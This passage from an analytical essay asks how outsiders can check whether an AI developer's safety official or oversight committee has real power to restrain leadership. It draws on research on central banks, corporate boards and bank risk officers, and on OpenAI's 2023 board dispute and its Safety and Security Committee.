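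Hansen and McMahon also considered other explanations. If members had been learning about the economy from the same data, their views should have moved closer together, but their cut-offs moved apart. If members had been seeking reappointment, they might have changed their votes as the end of a term approached, but they did not. The pattern also remained after Hansen and McMahon removed the committee's first 18 meetings, when members might have been trying to establish the committee's reputation rather than their own. None of these checks rules out every other motive, but together they make reputation-building a plausible explanation.

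Posing as strict can still do some good. In simulations of 60 meetings, a committee whose newcomers tried to build a reputation made 4.0 mistakes on average, compared with 6.3 for one whose members voted like veterans from the start. The benefit came mainly from outside members, who were less expert than the Bank's staff and more tolerant of inflation, because their wish to look strict offset that tolerance. A safety official who is friendly to the leadership but poses as strict would likewise restrain it for a time, and outsiders would be mistaken only if they expected her to continue.

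For the same reason, Hansen and McMahon recommend regular turnover and publishing individual votes. A developer could do both, but outsiders would learn more slowly. A committee that meets monthly makes its first 18 decisions in a year and a half, while a safety official who ruled on six major releases a year would need three years.

### How well outsiders read central bankers

Financial markets give some evidence of whether outsiders think they can judge an appointee from her earlier record. In *Do Markets Care Who Chairs the Central Bank?*, Kuttner and Posen (2010) examined how exchange rates and bond yields responded to 50 appointments and 12 unexpected departures of central bank governors in 15 countries. They used press reports to class 42 of these 62 events as news and the other 20 as appointments that people already expected.

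Kuttner and Posen checked whether market prices moved unusually far in either direction on the day an appointment was announced, compared with the preceding 90 days. They checked both directions because investors might judge each appointee individually, in which case prices could move either way. If investors instead distrusted every newcomer until he had proved himself, new appointments should usually have weakened the currency or raised bond yields.

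They found significant market reactions, especially in exchange rates and when the choice was a surprise. In 12 of the 62 cases, the exchange rate moved by more than twice its usual daily variation. We would expect about three such moves if changes followed a bell curve and the news had no effect. The reactions were positive in some cases and negative in others, so markets did not seem to treat all newcomers as weak.

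This shows that investors thought they had learned something, but they may have been wrong. Investors also reacted more strongly when the central bank lacked independence or a clear monetary target. A governor with a firm inflation target has less room to act on personal preferences, so those preferences matter less to investors. Similarly, a developer with precise, binding release rules would depend less on outsiders' ability to judge its safety official.

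The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provides evidence on whether reputations last. In *Perceived FOMC*, Bordo and Istrefi (2018) used newspaper reports to classify members who served over a 55-year period as hawks, who give priority to fighting inflation, or doves, who give priority to growth. About 70% kept the same label throughout their time on the committee. Most of the others switched sides, and the preferences of the rest remained unknown to markets.

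If a safety official's reputation were equally stable, her record would be a useful but imperfect guide. Even the 70% may be too high, because journalists sometimes repeat an old label without checking it against recent behaviour. The label is also relative, so a safety official may keep her reputation as the strictest person in the company while everyone there, including her, becomes more willing to take risks.

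A candidate's biography may help with this check, partly because candidates cannot change it to impress anyone. In the later version of their study, Bordo and Istrefi found that hawks were more likely to have attended universities linked to the Chicago school of economics, while doves were more likely to have attended strongly Keynesian universities and to have been born when unemployment was high.

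In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) estimated what inflation each member of the Federal Open Market Committee would expect if she learned mainly from the inflation she had lived through. These estimates helped predict members' votes, the tone of their speeches and differences between their inflation forecasts. A safety official who had lived through an industrial disaster might similarly give more weight to rare accidents, although the study does not test this.

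Other background facts are less useful. *Hawks and Doves at the FOMC*, by Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes, estimated members' preferences from what they said in the committee's meetings. It found little difference between governors chosen by different presidents, and no clear effect of career background. So outsiders should be careful about assuming a safety official is strict because she comes from a university or a campaign group.

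A change of position can be hard to interpret, as the choice of a new Federal Reserve chair in 2026 shows. President Trump chose Kevin Warsh, who had a reputation as a hawk from serving as a Federal Reserve governor between 2006 and 2011. In 2025, while Trump was demanding lower interest rates and looking for a new chair, Warsh argued for lower rates. He gave economic reasons, including the prospect that AI would raise productivity and so reduce inflation. Outsiders could not tell from his statements alone whether he had changed his mind or wanted to improve his chances. The case is a poor test of whether an old record predicts behaviour, because both the economy and his incentives had changed. The same problem arises when a safety researcher becomes more optimistic about a developer shortly before joining it.

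### When the leadership is unsure too

A leadership may also misjudge the person it appoints. *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets Under Uncertainty* (Muscatelli, 1998) studies a society that must choose a central banker without knowing exactly how much that person cares about inflation. If the uncertainty is large enough, society may do better to leave monetary policy with the government, despite its temptation to inflate.

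In the earlier central bank example, the loss was 2.50 whether the government kept control or appointed a banker known to share its preferences. Suppose the government tries to appoint a like-minded banker, but the weight he puts on output is equally likely to be three times as high as intended or a third as high. If the public learns his actual weight only after signing its wage contracts, the expected loss rises to about 3.1, so the government would have done better to keep control.

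Muscatelli also found that uncertainty is a reason to choose someone expected to be stricter than society. Suppose the government instead aims for a weight of 0.3, and the banker's actual weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The expected loss is then about 1.96, which is worse than the 1.73 with a banker known to have a weight of 0.3, but better than if the government keeps control. Here, even the more lenient of the two possible bankers is slightly stricter than the government.

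A leadership that sincerely wants to restrain itself therefore doesn't need to know a candidate's exact preferences, but it should leave a margin for error. It can also reduce the risk with tighter rules. Muscatelli found that when society is very unsure of the banker's preferences, a target the banker must meet on average can be better than one he can miss for a penalty. The banker then responds less efficiently to shocks, but his preferences have less effect. For a safety official, the equivalent would be a list of test results that require a delay, whoever holds the post.

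### Directors who are independent on paper

Company boards show how easily formal independence can hide agreement. At large American companies, *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) looked for social ties between directors and chief executives, such as a shared university or home region. By the usual standard, which considers financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent. When Hwang and Kim also counted social ties, the figure fell to 62%.

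Boards that met both standards paid their chief executives less, and tied their pay and risk of dismissal more closely to the company's performance. This fits the idea that directors are more lenient with people they have more in common with. But companies were not randomly assigned to different kinds of board, so the pattern could also arise because powerful chief executives obtain both friendlier directors and higher pay.

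Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simpler measure. They counted directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, since the chief executive probably influenced their appointment. Where more of the directors were co-opted, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance and were paid more. The share of directors who were both independent and appointed before the chief executive explained these outcomes better than the usual measure of independence did.

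Outsiders can easily check when someone was appointed, but the date is a rough guide to that person's preferences. Christiano would count as co-opted because he joined OpenAI's board long after Altman became chief executive, yet he publicly disagrees with much of the industry about risk. Appointment dates are more useful as a warning about the whole board, because a chief executive who stays long enough may end up with a board appointed entirely during his tenure.

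Social ties are also hard to interpret in a specialised field. Many of the people qualified to judge a dangerous model may have studied together, worked for the same laboratories or received money from the same donors. A rule that excluded all of them could leave a developer with independent directors who couldn't understand the tests. Disclosing the ties and including some directors who don't share them would be better. Friends also don't always agree, and an official may be franker with a chief executive she has known for years.

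These studies mostly measured how boards handled pay and dismissal, which are easier to compare across companies than safety decisions. The findings give good reason to doubt the label "independent", but they do not show how much a social tie would affect a decision to release a dangerous model.

### What silence reveals

After the appointment, outsiders can watch how often the official objects. Suppose a strict official would publicly object to 30% of releases and a friendly one to 5%, and outsiders initially think the two equally likely. The chance that a strict official would let five releases pass without objecting is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For a friendly official it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Five releases without an objection therefore reduce the probability that she is strict from 50% to

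17 / (17 + 77) ≈ 18%

If she objected to the sixth release, the probability that she is strict would rise to about 57%, because a strict official is six times as likely to object. This assumes each release is a separate test. Outsiders would learn much less from five small updates to the same model than from five new models.

It also assumes that outsiders would hear about every objection. Many would probably stay private, because the official might raise a concern in a meeting, win an extra month of testing and then approve the release. If only one in three objections became public, five releases without a public objection would lower the probability that the official is strict to about 39%.

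The other explanation for silence is that the leadership has learned what the official will refuse. If it expects her to reject a model, it may delay the model, add safeguards or drop the project before asking her. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust to what someone with power is likely to do, so outsiders may not see that person's influence. An official who never objects may therefore be an ally of the leadership, or a critic it takes seriously enough to change its plans in advance.

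Suppose the leadership withdraws five out of every six releases that the official would have refused. Of 100 planned releases, the strict official would have refused 30. The leadership withdraws 25 of these, so she sees 75 and objects to five, or about 7%. The friendly official would have refused five of the 100, and after the withdrawals she objects to fewer than 1% of the releases she sees. The table compares the possibilities.

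| What happens to objections | Strict official's visible objections | Friendly official's visible objections | Chance she is strict after five quiet releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are public | 30% | 5% | 18% |
| One in three is public | 10% | 1.7% | 39% |
| The leadership anticipates five in six | 6.7% | 0.9% | 43% |
| The leadership anticipates all of them | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In the last case, outsiders can't learn anything about the official from her silence, even though a strict official has stopped 30% of the planned releases. If they counted objections, they would think the strict official was powerless when she was most effective.

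Objections can mislead as well. A leadership that wants its friendly official to look strict might propose a minor release it doesn't mind losing and let her block it. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to an objection that clearly hurt the company, such as one that delayed a product it had already advertised.

How much a member's vote reveals also depends on the institution's customs. Hansen and McMahon point out that the Bank of England encourages members to vote for the policy they prefer, while members of the Federal Open Market Committee typically do not vote against the chair's proposal. The lack of a dissenting vote is therefore weaker evidence of agreement at the Committee than at the Bank, and speeches may be a better guide to what Committee members think.

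To interpret an official's silence, outsiders need to know what happened before the final decision. A developer could record every planned release when testing begins, along with any objection, change or withdrawal, and publish the totals after a delay. An outside auditor could check the record without revealing commercial secrets. The record would not settle every case, because leaders might drop a model for business reasons and credit the official, or discuss plans with her informally before recording them. But if many projects changed after she raised concerns, outsiders would have better evidence of her strictness than the releases alone provide.

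## Checking whether the appointee has real power

A developer can announce its safety official's name but keep her contract private, so outsiders cannot tell what she has the power to stop. Leaders who gain from appearing restrained may gain even more by secretly taking that power away.

### A hidden side deal

Suppose a regulator can either rely on a developer's own safety review or inspect every release itself. If it relies on the review, the developer can hold back a model whose safety is in doubt or release it early. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the regulator and the developer.

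| What the regulator does | What happens to a doubtful model | Value to the leadership | Value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the review | The developer holds it back | 3 | 2 |
| Relies on the review | The developer releases it early | 4 | −2 |
| Inspects | The regulator decides | 1 | 0 |

A leadership that decides alone would release the model early, to get 4 instead of 3. The regulator expects this and inspects, so the leadership gets only 1. It would do better with an official who always holds doubtful models back, provided that the regulator can see her terms and nobody can change them. The regulator would then rely on the review, and the leadership would get 3.

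Suppose the regulator sees only the official's name. If it relies on the review, the leadership gains 1 by releasing a doubtful model early. If the official would agree to the release for something worth 0.5 to her, such as a larger research budget, any private payment between 0.5 and 1 makes both better off. The regulator can anticipate such a deal without finding one, so it inspects, and the leadership's payoff returns to 1.

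Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed generally that if outsiders cannot observe the official's contract, delegation leads to the same Nash equilibria as no delegation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In the example, the regulator cannot rely on the review in equilibrium, because if it did, the leadership would gain by releasing early.

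In this example, the leadership could not buy an official who would want more than 1 to give way. But her convictions would not stop the leadership from making her verdict advisory through a secret clause, which would cost it nothing.

Katz's result assumes that everyone knows the leadership could write a contract that solves the usual problems of motivating an employee. Katz thinks the leadership typically can't, and in that case terms that serve an ordinary purpose may also bind it. For example, a safety researcher who dislikes financial risk might insist on a fixed salary instead of shares. Outsiders who knew she disliked risk could expect her to have no financial stake in an early release, even if they never saw the contract.

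Secrecy also hurts a leadership that has made no side deal, because the regulator inspects it anyway. That gives it a reason to publish the official's terms. If a leadership keeps them private, outsiders should suspect that they are weak, although companies also keep contracts private for ordinary reasons.

### Terms that outsiders see imperfectly

Publishing the terms might not be enough if outsiders can misread them. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that even slight errors in observing a commitment can destroy its value. Suppose a journalist reports whether the official has real power and is right 99% of the time. If the regulator were certain that the official had real power, it would dismiss a report that she lacked it as one of the journalist's rare errors and rely on her review anyway. The leadership could then take away her power without consequence, so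 the regulator would be wrong to be certain.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that this conclusion depends on both sides choosing predictably. If they can choose partly at random, there is also an equilibrium in which the leadership keeps most of the benefit of commitment. In the example, the leadership gives the official real power 99% of the time. The regulator relies on the review after every favourable report and after about two thirds of unfavourable ones. The leadership gets 2.99 on average, almost as much as it would with perfect observation.

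Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. The first player in each pair could commit to a move that would earn 4.80 marks instead of 3.20 if the second player responded in his own best interest. The second player received a signal about the first player's choice, which was right 99% of the time for twenty pairs and 90% of the time for another twenty.

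With the more accurate signals, 13 of the 20 first players committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With the less accurate ones, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with 10% errors, 9 of 11 first players committed in each of the last three rounds. Across all sessions, second players who received a signal of commitment acted against it in only 16 of 212 cases. Second players evidently learned to trust an imperfect signal, and first players learned that committing was worthwhile.

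This is reassuring about honest mistakes. But the experimenters decided at random which signals would be wrong, by drawing numbered chips, whereas a developer can choose which parts of a contract to publish. The experiment therefore gives no reason to trust a signal that the sender can manipulate.

Outsiders also have to bother to check. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing a commitment makes it worth no more than an unobservable one. A regulator that is sure the official has real power won't pay a lawyer to read her contract. But if nobody reads it, the leadership has no reason to give her that power. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if people are not fully rational. A practical remedy is to require someone, perhaps an auditor, to read the contract every year, whatever they expect to find.

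### When a secret contract can still work

Katz's result leaves room for some appointments on secret terms. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) studies cases in which outsiders can see that someone has hired a delegate but cannot see her instructions. In the paper's example, two people divide $6. The first offers the second either $1 or $5, and if the second refuses, both get nothing. If the second person bargains for himself, he will accept $1, so the first offers $1. But he can instead hire a delegate who earns her fee only if she refuses $1 or accepts $5. If the first person thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the delegate has these instructions, he does best to offer $5.

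Secrecy does less harm here because the employer has no reason to weaken the delegate. Once the other side offers $5, a tough delegate accepts it just as a compliant one would. But in the regulator example, the regulator's trust makes the side deal profitable. Hidden terms can therefore support a threat that nobody expects to carry out, but not a promise that the leadership will want to break.

A developer could face both situations. Suppose a large customer wants a new model in March. The leadership would prefer June but would accept March to keep the contract. If the customer believes that the safety official would refuse March, it will ask for June, and the leadership will be glad to have her. But if the leadership itself wants to release in March, she needs terms that outsiders can check.

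Koçkesen and Ok argue that outsiders should usually expect a delegate to be tough, because hiring her costs money and a delegate who accepted $1 would get her employer no more than he could have got alone. This reasoning is less convincing for a safety official, because leadership might also hire her for her expertise or publicity.

They also assume that nobody changes the contract once bargaining begins. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, drop this assumption. If the customer insists on March, the leadership and the official could agree on new instructions and save the deal. A customer who expects this will ask for March. When the contract is easy to change and everyone involved can see what has happened, it has no effect, even if it was public at the start.

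A contract can survive if one of its parties cannot see why the other wants to change it. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's bargaining example, a third party has to agree to any change but does not know what the other side has offered. It may suspect that the request is only an attempt to pay it less, so it refuses and the original contract still binds. In another of their games, the same ignorance does not help. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) also finds that a public contract sometimes binds even if the parties can renegotiate it in secret. In their model, this depends on how each side's best action changes with the other's and how much each side's actions affect the other.

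Outsiders cannot judge an appointee's power from the original contract alone, because it could be amended. They also need to know who must consent to an amendment and whether they would hear about it. McCallum and Jensen raised the same problem about governments that appoint central bankers.

### Formal and real authority

Even a public veto that nobody can revoke may stop very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows much less than the subordinate and their aims are not too far apart, she approves what he proposes, because her own guess would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal right to decide.

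A safety official with a veto is in the superior's position, and the product team that built the model is in the subordinate's. Suppose that with full information she would approve 70 of 100 planned releases and refuse 30, and that she values each good release at 1 and each bad one at −2. If she knows nothing about the individual models, approving them all gives her 70 − 60 = 10 and refusing them all gives her 0, so she approves them all and her veto has no effect. If she learns the facts about one model in five, she stops 6 releases instead of 30.

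A stricter official would be harder to keep uninformed. If each bad release counts as −3 for her, approving everything gives her 70 − 90 = −20, so she refuses any model she has not been able to examine. The team then has to show her its results to get anything released. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point: if some projects would harm the superior, she can use her formal authority to make the subordinate disclose the information that rules them out. An official with a veto but no information therefore lacks real power mainly if she approves when in doubt.

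The team may not volunteer information to the official. In the model, a subordinate gains from informing his superior only if he would get more from her informed choice than he expects to get if she stays uninformed. If the team expects 40% of its ideal benefit when the official is well informed and 70% when she is not, it will say nothing. The more she disagrees with the team, the more likely it is to stay silent, so a dissenting official especially needs a right to see the evidence herself.

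Her supervision can also change how hard the team works. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates put less effort into developing proposals when they expect a superior to overrule them. But they say closer monitoring improves behaviour in cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. So an official who checks whether engineers ran a required test should make them more careful. If she often replaces their ideas for making a model safer, they may stop looking for new ones.

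### What to look for in the terms

Outsiders can learn a lot about an official's position from ordinary company documents. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) measures risk managers' standing at American banks, largely using annual reports and the proxy statements that listed companies send shareholders before a vote. A privately held AI developer usually has to publish much less, so outsiders depend more on what it discloses voluntarily and on events they can observe. The table lists seven terms that affect an official's power.

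| Term | What would verify it | How a leadership could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of her decisions | A charter or board resolution that lists them | Call a release a "preview" or an "update" |
| Veto or advice | The clause on what follows a refusal; a release that stays blocked | Send the decision to another committee |
| Access to information | A written right to see test results and question staff; a log of what she received and when | Deliver results the night before, or keep doubts out of writing |
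| Staff and budget | Audited figures for people, money and computing power | Count product engineers as safety staff |
| Pay and equity | Disclosure of her salary, shares and bonus conditions | Promise her a later job or a research grant |
| Dismissal | The bylaws and her contract; the stated reasons if she leaves | Abolish her post, or let her term expire |
| Right to publish dissent | Her confidentiality agreement; a published objection | Declare the evidence a trade secret |

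Leaders may hand over many small decisions and keep the large ones, so the scope of the appointee's job matters. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors are more willing to delegate decisions that matter little to them. A charter would be harder to evade if it covered training, internal use and public release, and defined each by what people do with the model.

If the official has a veto, outsiders should check what happens when she does nothing. A team that needs her signature for every release has to give her enough time and evidence to decide, whereas a team that can release unless she objects by a deadline benefits from any delay in informing her. A record of blocked updates is weak evidence that she could block the company's main product because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, a superior can build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone while still intervening in important ones.

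A shortage of staff can weaken a veto even if the charter stays the same. Suppose a proper review takes one reviewer 20 working days, and the official has two reviewers who each work 220 days a year. Together they can review 22 releases or updates a year. If the developer plans 60, the official has full information about only 37% of them. In the earlier example, an official who approves when in doubt would then stop about 11 releases in 100 instead of 30. Aghion and Tirole describe the same effect when decisions are urgent. For example, company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it as it stands.

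An official's pay compared with other executives' pay can show how much the company values her. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study by Keys and colleagues, who measured risk managers' power at mortgage lenders by their share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Lenders that gave their risk managers a larger share had lower default rates on the mortgages they issued. But high pay can also make an official reluctant to risk her job, so outsiders should find out who sets her bonus and what she has to do to earn it. A bonus for launching products on time would undermine her even if she owned no shares.

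An appointee's protection against dismissal depends on which reasons the contract permits and who must agree. A contract that allows dismissal only for misconduct, as US law has done for the heads of some agencies, protects her better than one that also allows it for "loss of confidence". Requiring several people to agree also helps if they think independently. If three people each have a 50% chance of supporting her dismissal, all three will support it one time in eight when their views are unrelated, but one time in two when they always follow the chief executive.

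A right to publish dissent works best when the official has to state publicly, for every release, whether she agreed, because outsiders will then notice when a statement is missing.

No published document can prove that there is no secret side agreement. The official and the leadership could both sign a public statement that none exists, and an auditor could ask each of them about it separately every year. These steps would make a written side agreement risky, because either of them might later reveal it, but would do little about an unspoken understanding that cooperative officials are reappointed.

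### Chief risk officers at banks

Banks provide evidence on what happens when a company appoints officials to restrain the company's risk-taking. Many American banks created the post of chief risk officer in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed banking groups, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index based on whether the group had an officer responsible for risk across the company, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk.

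They measured tail risk, their main outcome, as a group's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Groups with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Ellul and Yerramilli argue that executives and traders can earn large bonuses from bets that pay off in most years and fail badly in a few. Regulators and investors find such bets hard to recognise, so a bank needs someone inside it with enough standing to stop them. Ellul and Yerramilli also consider the competing possibility that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while traders keep the real power. If all banks did this, the index should have been unrelated to risk.

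Cautious banks might also both take fewer risks and give risk managers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in the decade after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The groups with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than others over that decade, and did not strengthen them more than others did. This suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its risks and its controls. To allow for lasting differences between groups, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each group with itself in different years, and the link between the index and tail risk remained. They acknowledge that changes in a bank's attitude to risk over time are very difficult to separate from the effect of the risk function, but their further tests suggest that such changes do not explain the whole result.

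*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that after many banks appointed chief risk officers, their holdings of new and untested financial derivatives rose sharply. According to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), the study covered the 157 largest American banks, and those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

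Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the officers had their own agenda, which was to get the highest return for a given amount of risk. Pernell says in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers reduced the cushions banks had kept as a margin for error and used derivatives to raise risk to the limit of what was allowed. The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards. Once a bank had appointed someone to oversee risk, other managers may have become less careful about it.

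The two studies measured different things. A bank with a powerless risk officer would count as having one in a comparison of banks with and without the post, but would score low on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. The outcomes also differ, because a bank can use derivatives either to protect itself against a loss or to bet on a gain. Ellul and Yerramilli's results on derivatives are mixed. In their 2010 draft, banks with strong risk functions traded derivatives less off their balance sheets. In the 2012 version, banks with larger derivatives operations tended to have stronger risk functions, possibly because a bank that trades more derivatives needs more risk management.

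Together, the two studies suggest that creating the post of risk officer can fail to restrain a bank, while giving the post high standing is associated with smaller losses. High standing may not be enough, because an officer who wants to take as much risk as the rules permit could use her influence to raise risk. Neither study assigned risk officers to banks at random, so this way of reconciling their findings remains an interpretation.

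An AI developer could repeat both problems that Pernell and colleagues describe. If it judges its safety official by how many models she helps release within the company's limits, she has a reason to approve models that only just meet those limits. Product teams may also test less thoroughly because they expect her department to find any flaws. Outsiders could look for the first problem in her job description and bonus conditions. They could detect the second only if they knew whether the teams' own testing had declined since her appointment.

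### How often boards vote against management

Votes against management are rare even on ordinary company boards, though they seem an obvious sign that an official on a board or committee has power. In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach examined the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed.

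At that rate, a board that considered ten releases would have a 78% chance of recording no disagreement, assuming the decisions were unrelated. Ten releases without recorded disagreement is therefore normal, and is little evidence of whether the members could have stopped one. The same record over 100 decisions would be more surprising, because the chance falls to about 8%.

A low rate can mean that members share management's views or lack the information to object. Like a single official's silence, it can also reflect withdrawn proposals or disagreements that members settled in private.

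The minutes are better evidence of influence than the votes. Boards asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. Many boards that almost always voted yes were therefore doing more than rubber-stamping, although a request for information does not show that the answer could have changed the decision.

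Management still controlled the boards' options, and presented only one on 99% of issues. A safety committee in that position can refuse a release, but it may never learn that engineers had also prepared a slower, safer plan. Its minutes would be more informative if they recorded which alternatives it saw.

These 11 companies may not be typical, since directors of a partly state-owned company answer to a government as well as to other shareholders. Their boards also dealt mostly with ordinary business, where disagreement may be rarer than over a dangerous model. The 2.5% figure is a reason not to expect frequent public clashes, but it is not a standard that a safety committee should have to meet.

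## Independent overseers on the boards of AI developers

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board normally has by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and most of the directors soon resigned.

### The dismissal that did not last

At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The non-profit had no shareholders and its directors chose their own successors, so investors could not vote them out. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed a majority, and on 17 November they removed Altman.

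Before Altman's dismissal, he and Toner quarreled over *Decoding Intentions*, a report she had co-written. It rated Anthropic's delay of Claude as a better signal than OpenAI's system card. According to the November 2023 New York Times article *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Altman complained that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as academic work. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her from the board. Altman was probably right about the weight. Any director who criticizes her company publicly has the same problem, because the statements that let outsiders verify her disagreement also give the leadership a reason to want her removed.

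The directors publicly gave a different reason for dismissing Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. A jury heard more about this in May 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, that he told different people opposite things. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors also criticised his honesty. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but denied trying to deceive the board, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

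As the directors described it, the dispute was largely about information. A board gets much of its information about a company from the chief executive, so directors who stop believing him may see no remedy except replacing him.

The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they also needed people to keep working for OpenAI afterwards. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many held equity that they expected to sell soon, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* describes how staff and Microsoft pressed the board to rehire him. The directors could have kept Altman out only by accepting that most of the staff would leave, and they had given employees little evidence that might have changed their minds. Posen argued that a central bank's legal independence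 needs a coalition in society to defend it, and OpenAI's directors had no such coalition.

Dismissing the chief executive is also a crude way to restrain a company. A director who objects to one release, but can only respond by removing the chief executive, will usually let the release go ahead. A committee that can delay the release can respond more proportionately, and employees are less likely to revolt over three weeks of extra testing than over a dismissal.

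### From an advisory committee to a legal commitment

The new board created such a committee, although at first it could only advise. OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee, and five of the company's technical managers were also members, so several members were reviewing their own work.

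The timing of OpenAI's new safety board invited suspicion because less than ten days earlier the company had dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

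In September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Altman was no longer a member, which Fortune (2024) interpreted as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

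Kolter brought expertise to OpenAI's board, but it is harder to tell whether his preferences differ from Altman's. When he joined, OpenAI (2024) described his research on making AI models robust and his team's automated methods for getting past chatbots' safeguards. He was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security start-up. This background doesn't show whether he would refuse a release that Altman wanted.

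The SSC's powers gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain says that plan would have left a non-profit devoted to philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could object to the restructuring, and they made keeping the SSC under the non-profit a condition of not objecting. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the results concessions in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

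*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. But they did change who could enforce it. A board can usually take back a power it has granted to its own committee with a vote. OpenAI has now promised two state officials that the committee will have this authority, and breaking that promise could lead to a lawsuit. In Jensen's terms, the agreements made the delegation harder to reverse.

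### What the committee can block, and who controls it

The most detailed public account of the committee's powers is OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025). It settles whether the SSC can stop a release, but leaves important terms to documents that OpenAI has not published. The table compares the terms the memorandum settles with those it leaves to the unpublished documents.

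| Matter | What the agreements provide | What outsiders do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | How many members must agree |
| Other decisions | A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security | The text of the contract and how OpenAI defines "safety and security" |
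| The chair | Sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, attends all company board meetings and receives the same information as its directors | How long the chair serves |
| Appointing and removing members | Nothing | The rules the Foundation follows |
| Changes | California must receive advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority | Whether the public would hear of it |
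| Publication | The company must report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission | What the SSC decided, and why |

The committee therefore has formal power over releases, but its power over training and internal testing is less certain. Its approval right covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which could include tests on unreleased models, but halting a release is the only stop the memorandum explicitly mentions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee might therefore learn of a problem only after the leadership has decided how to handle it.

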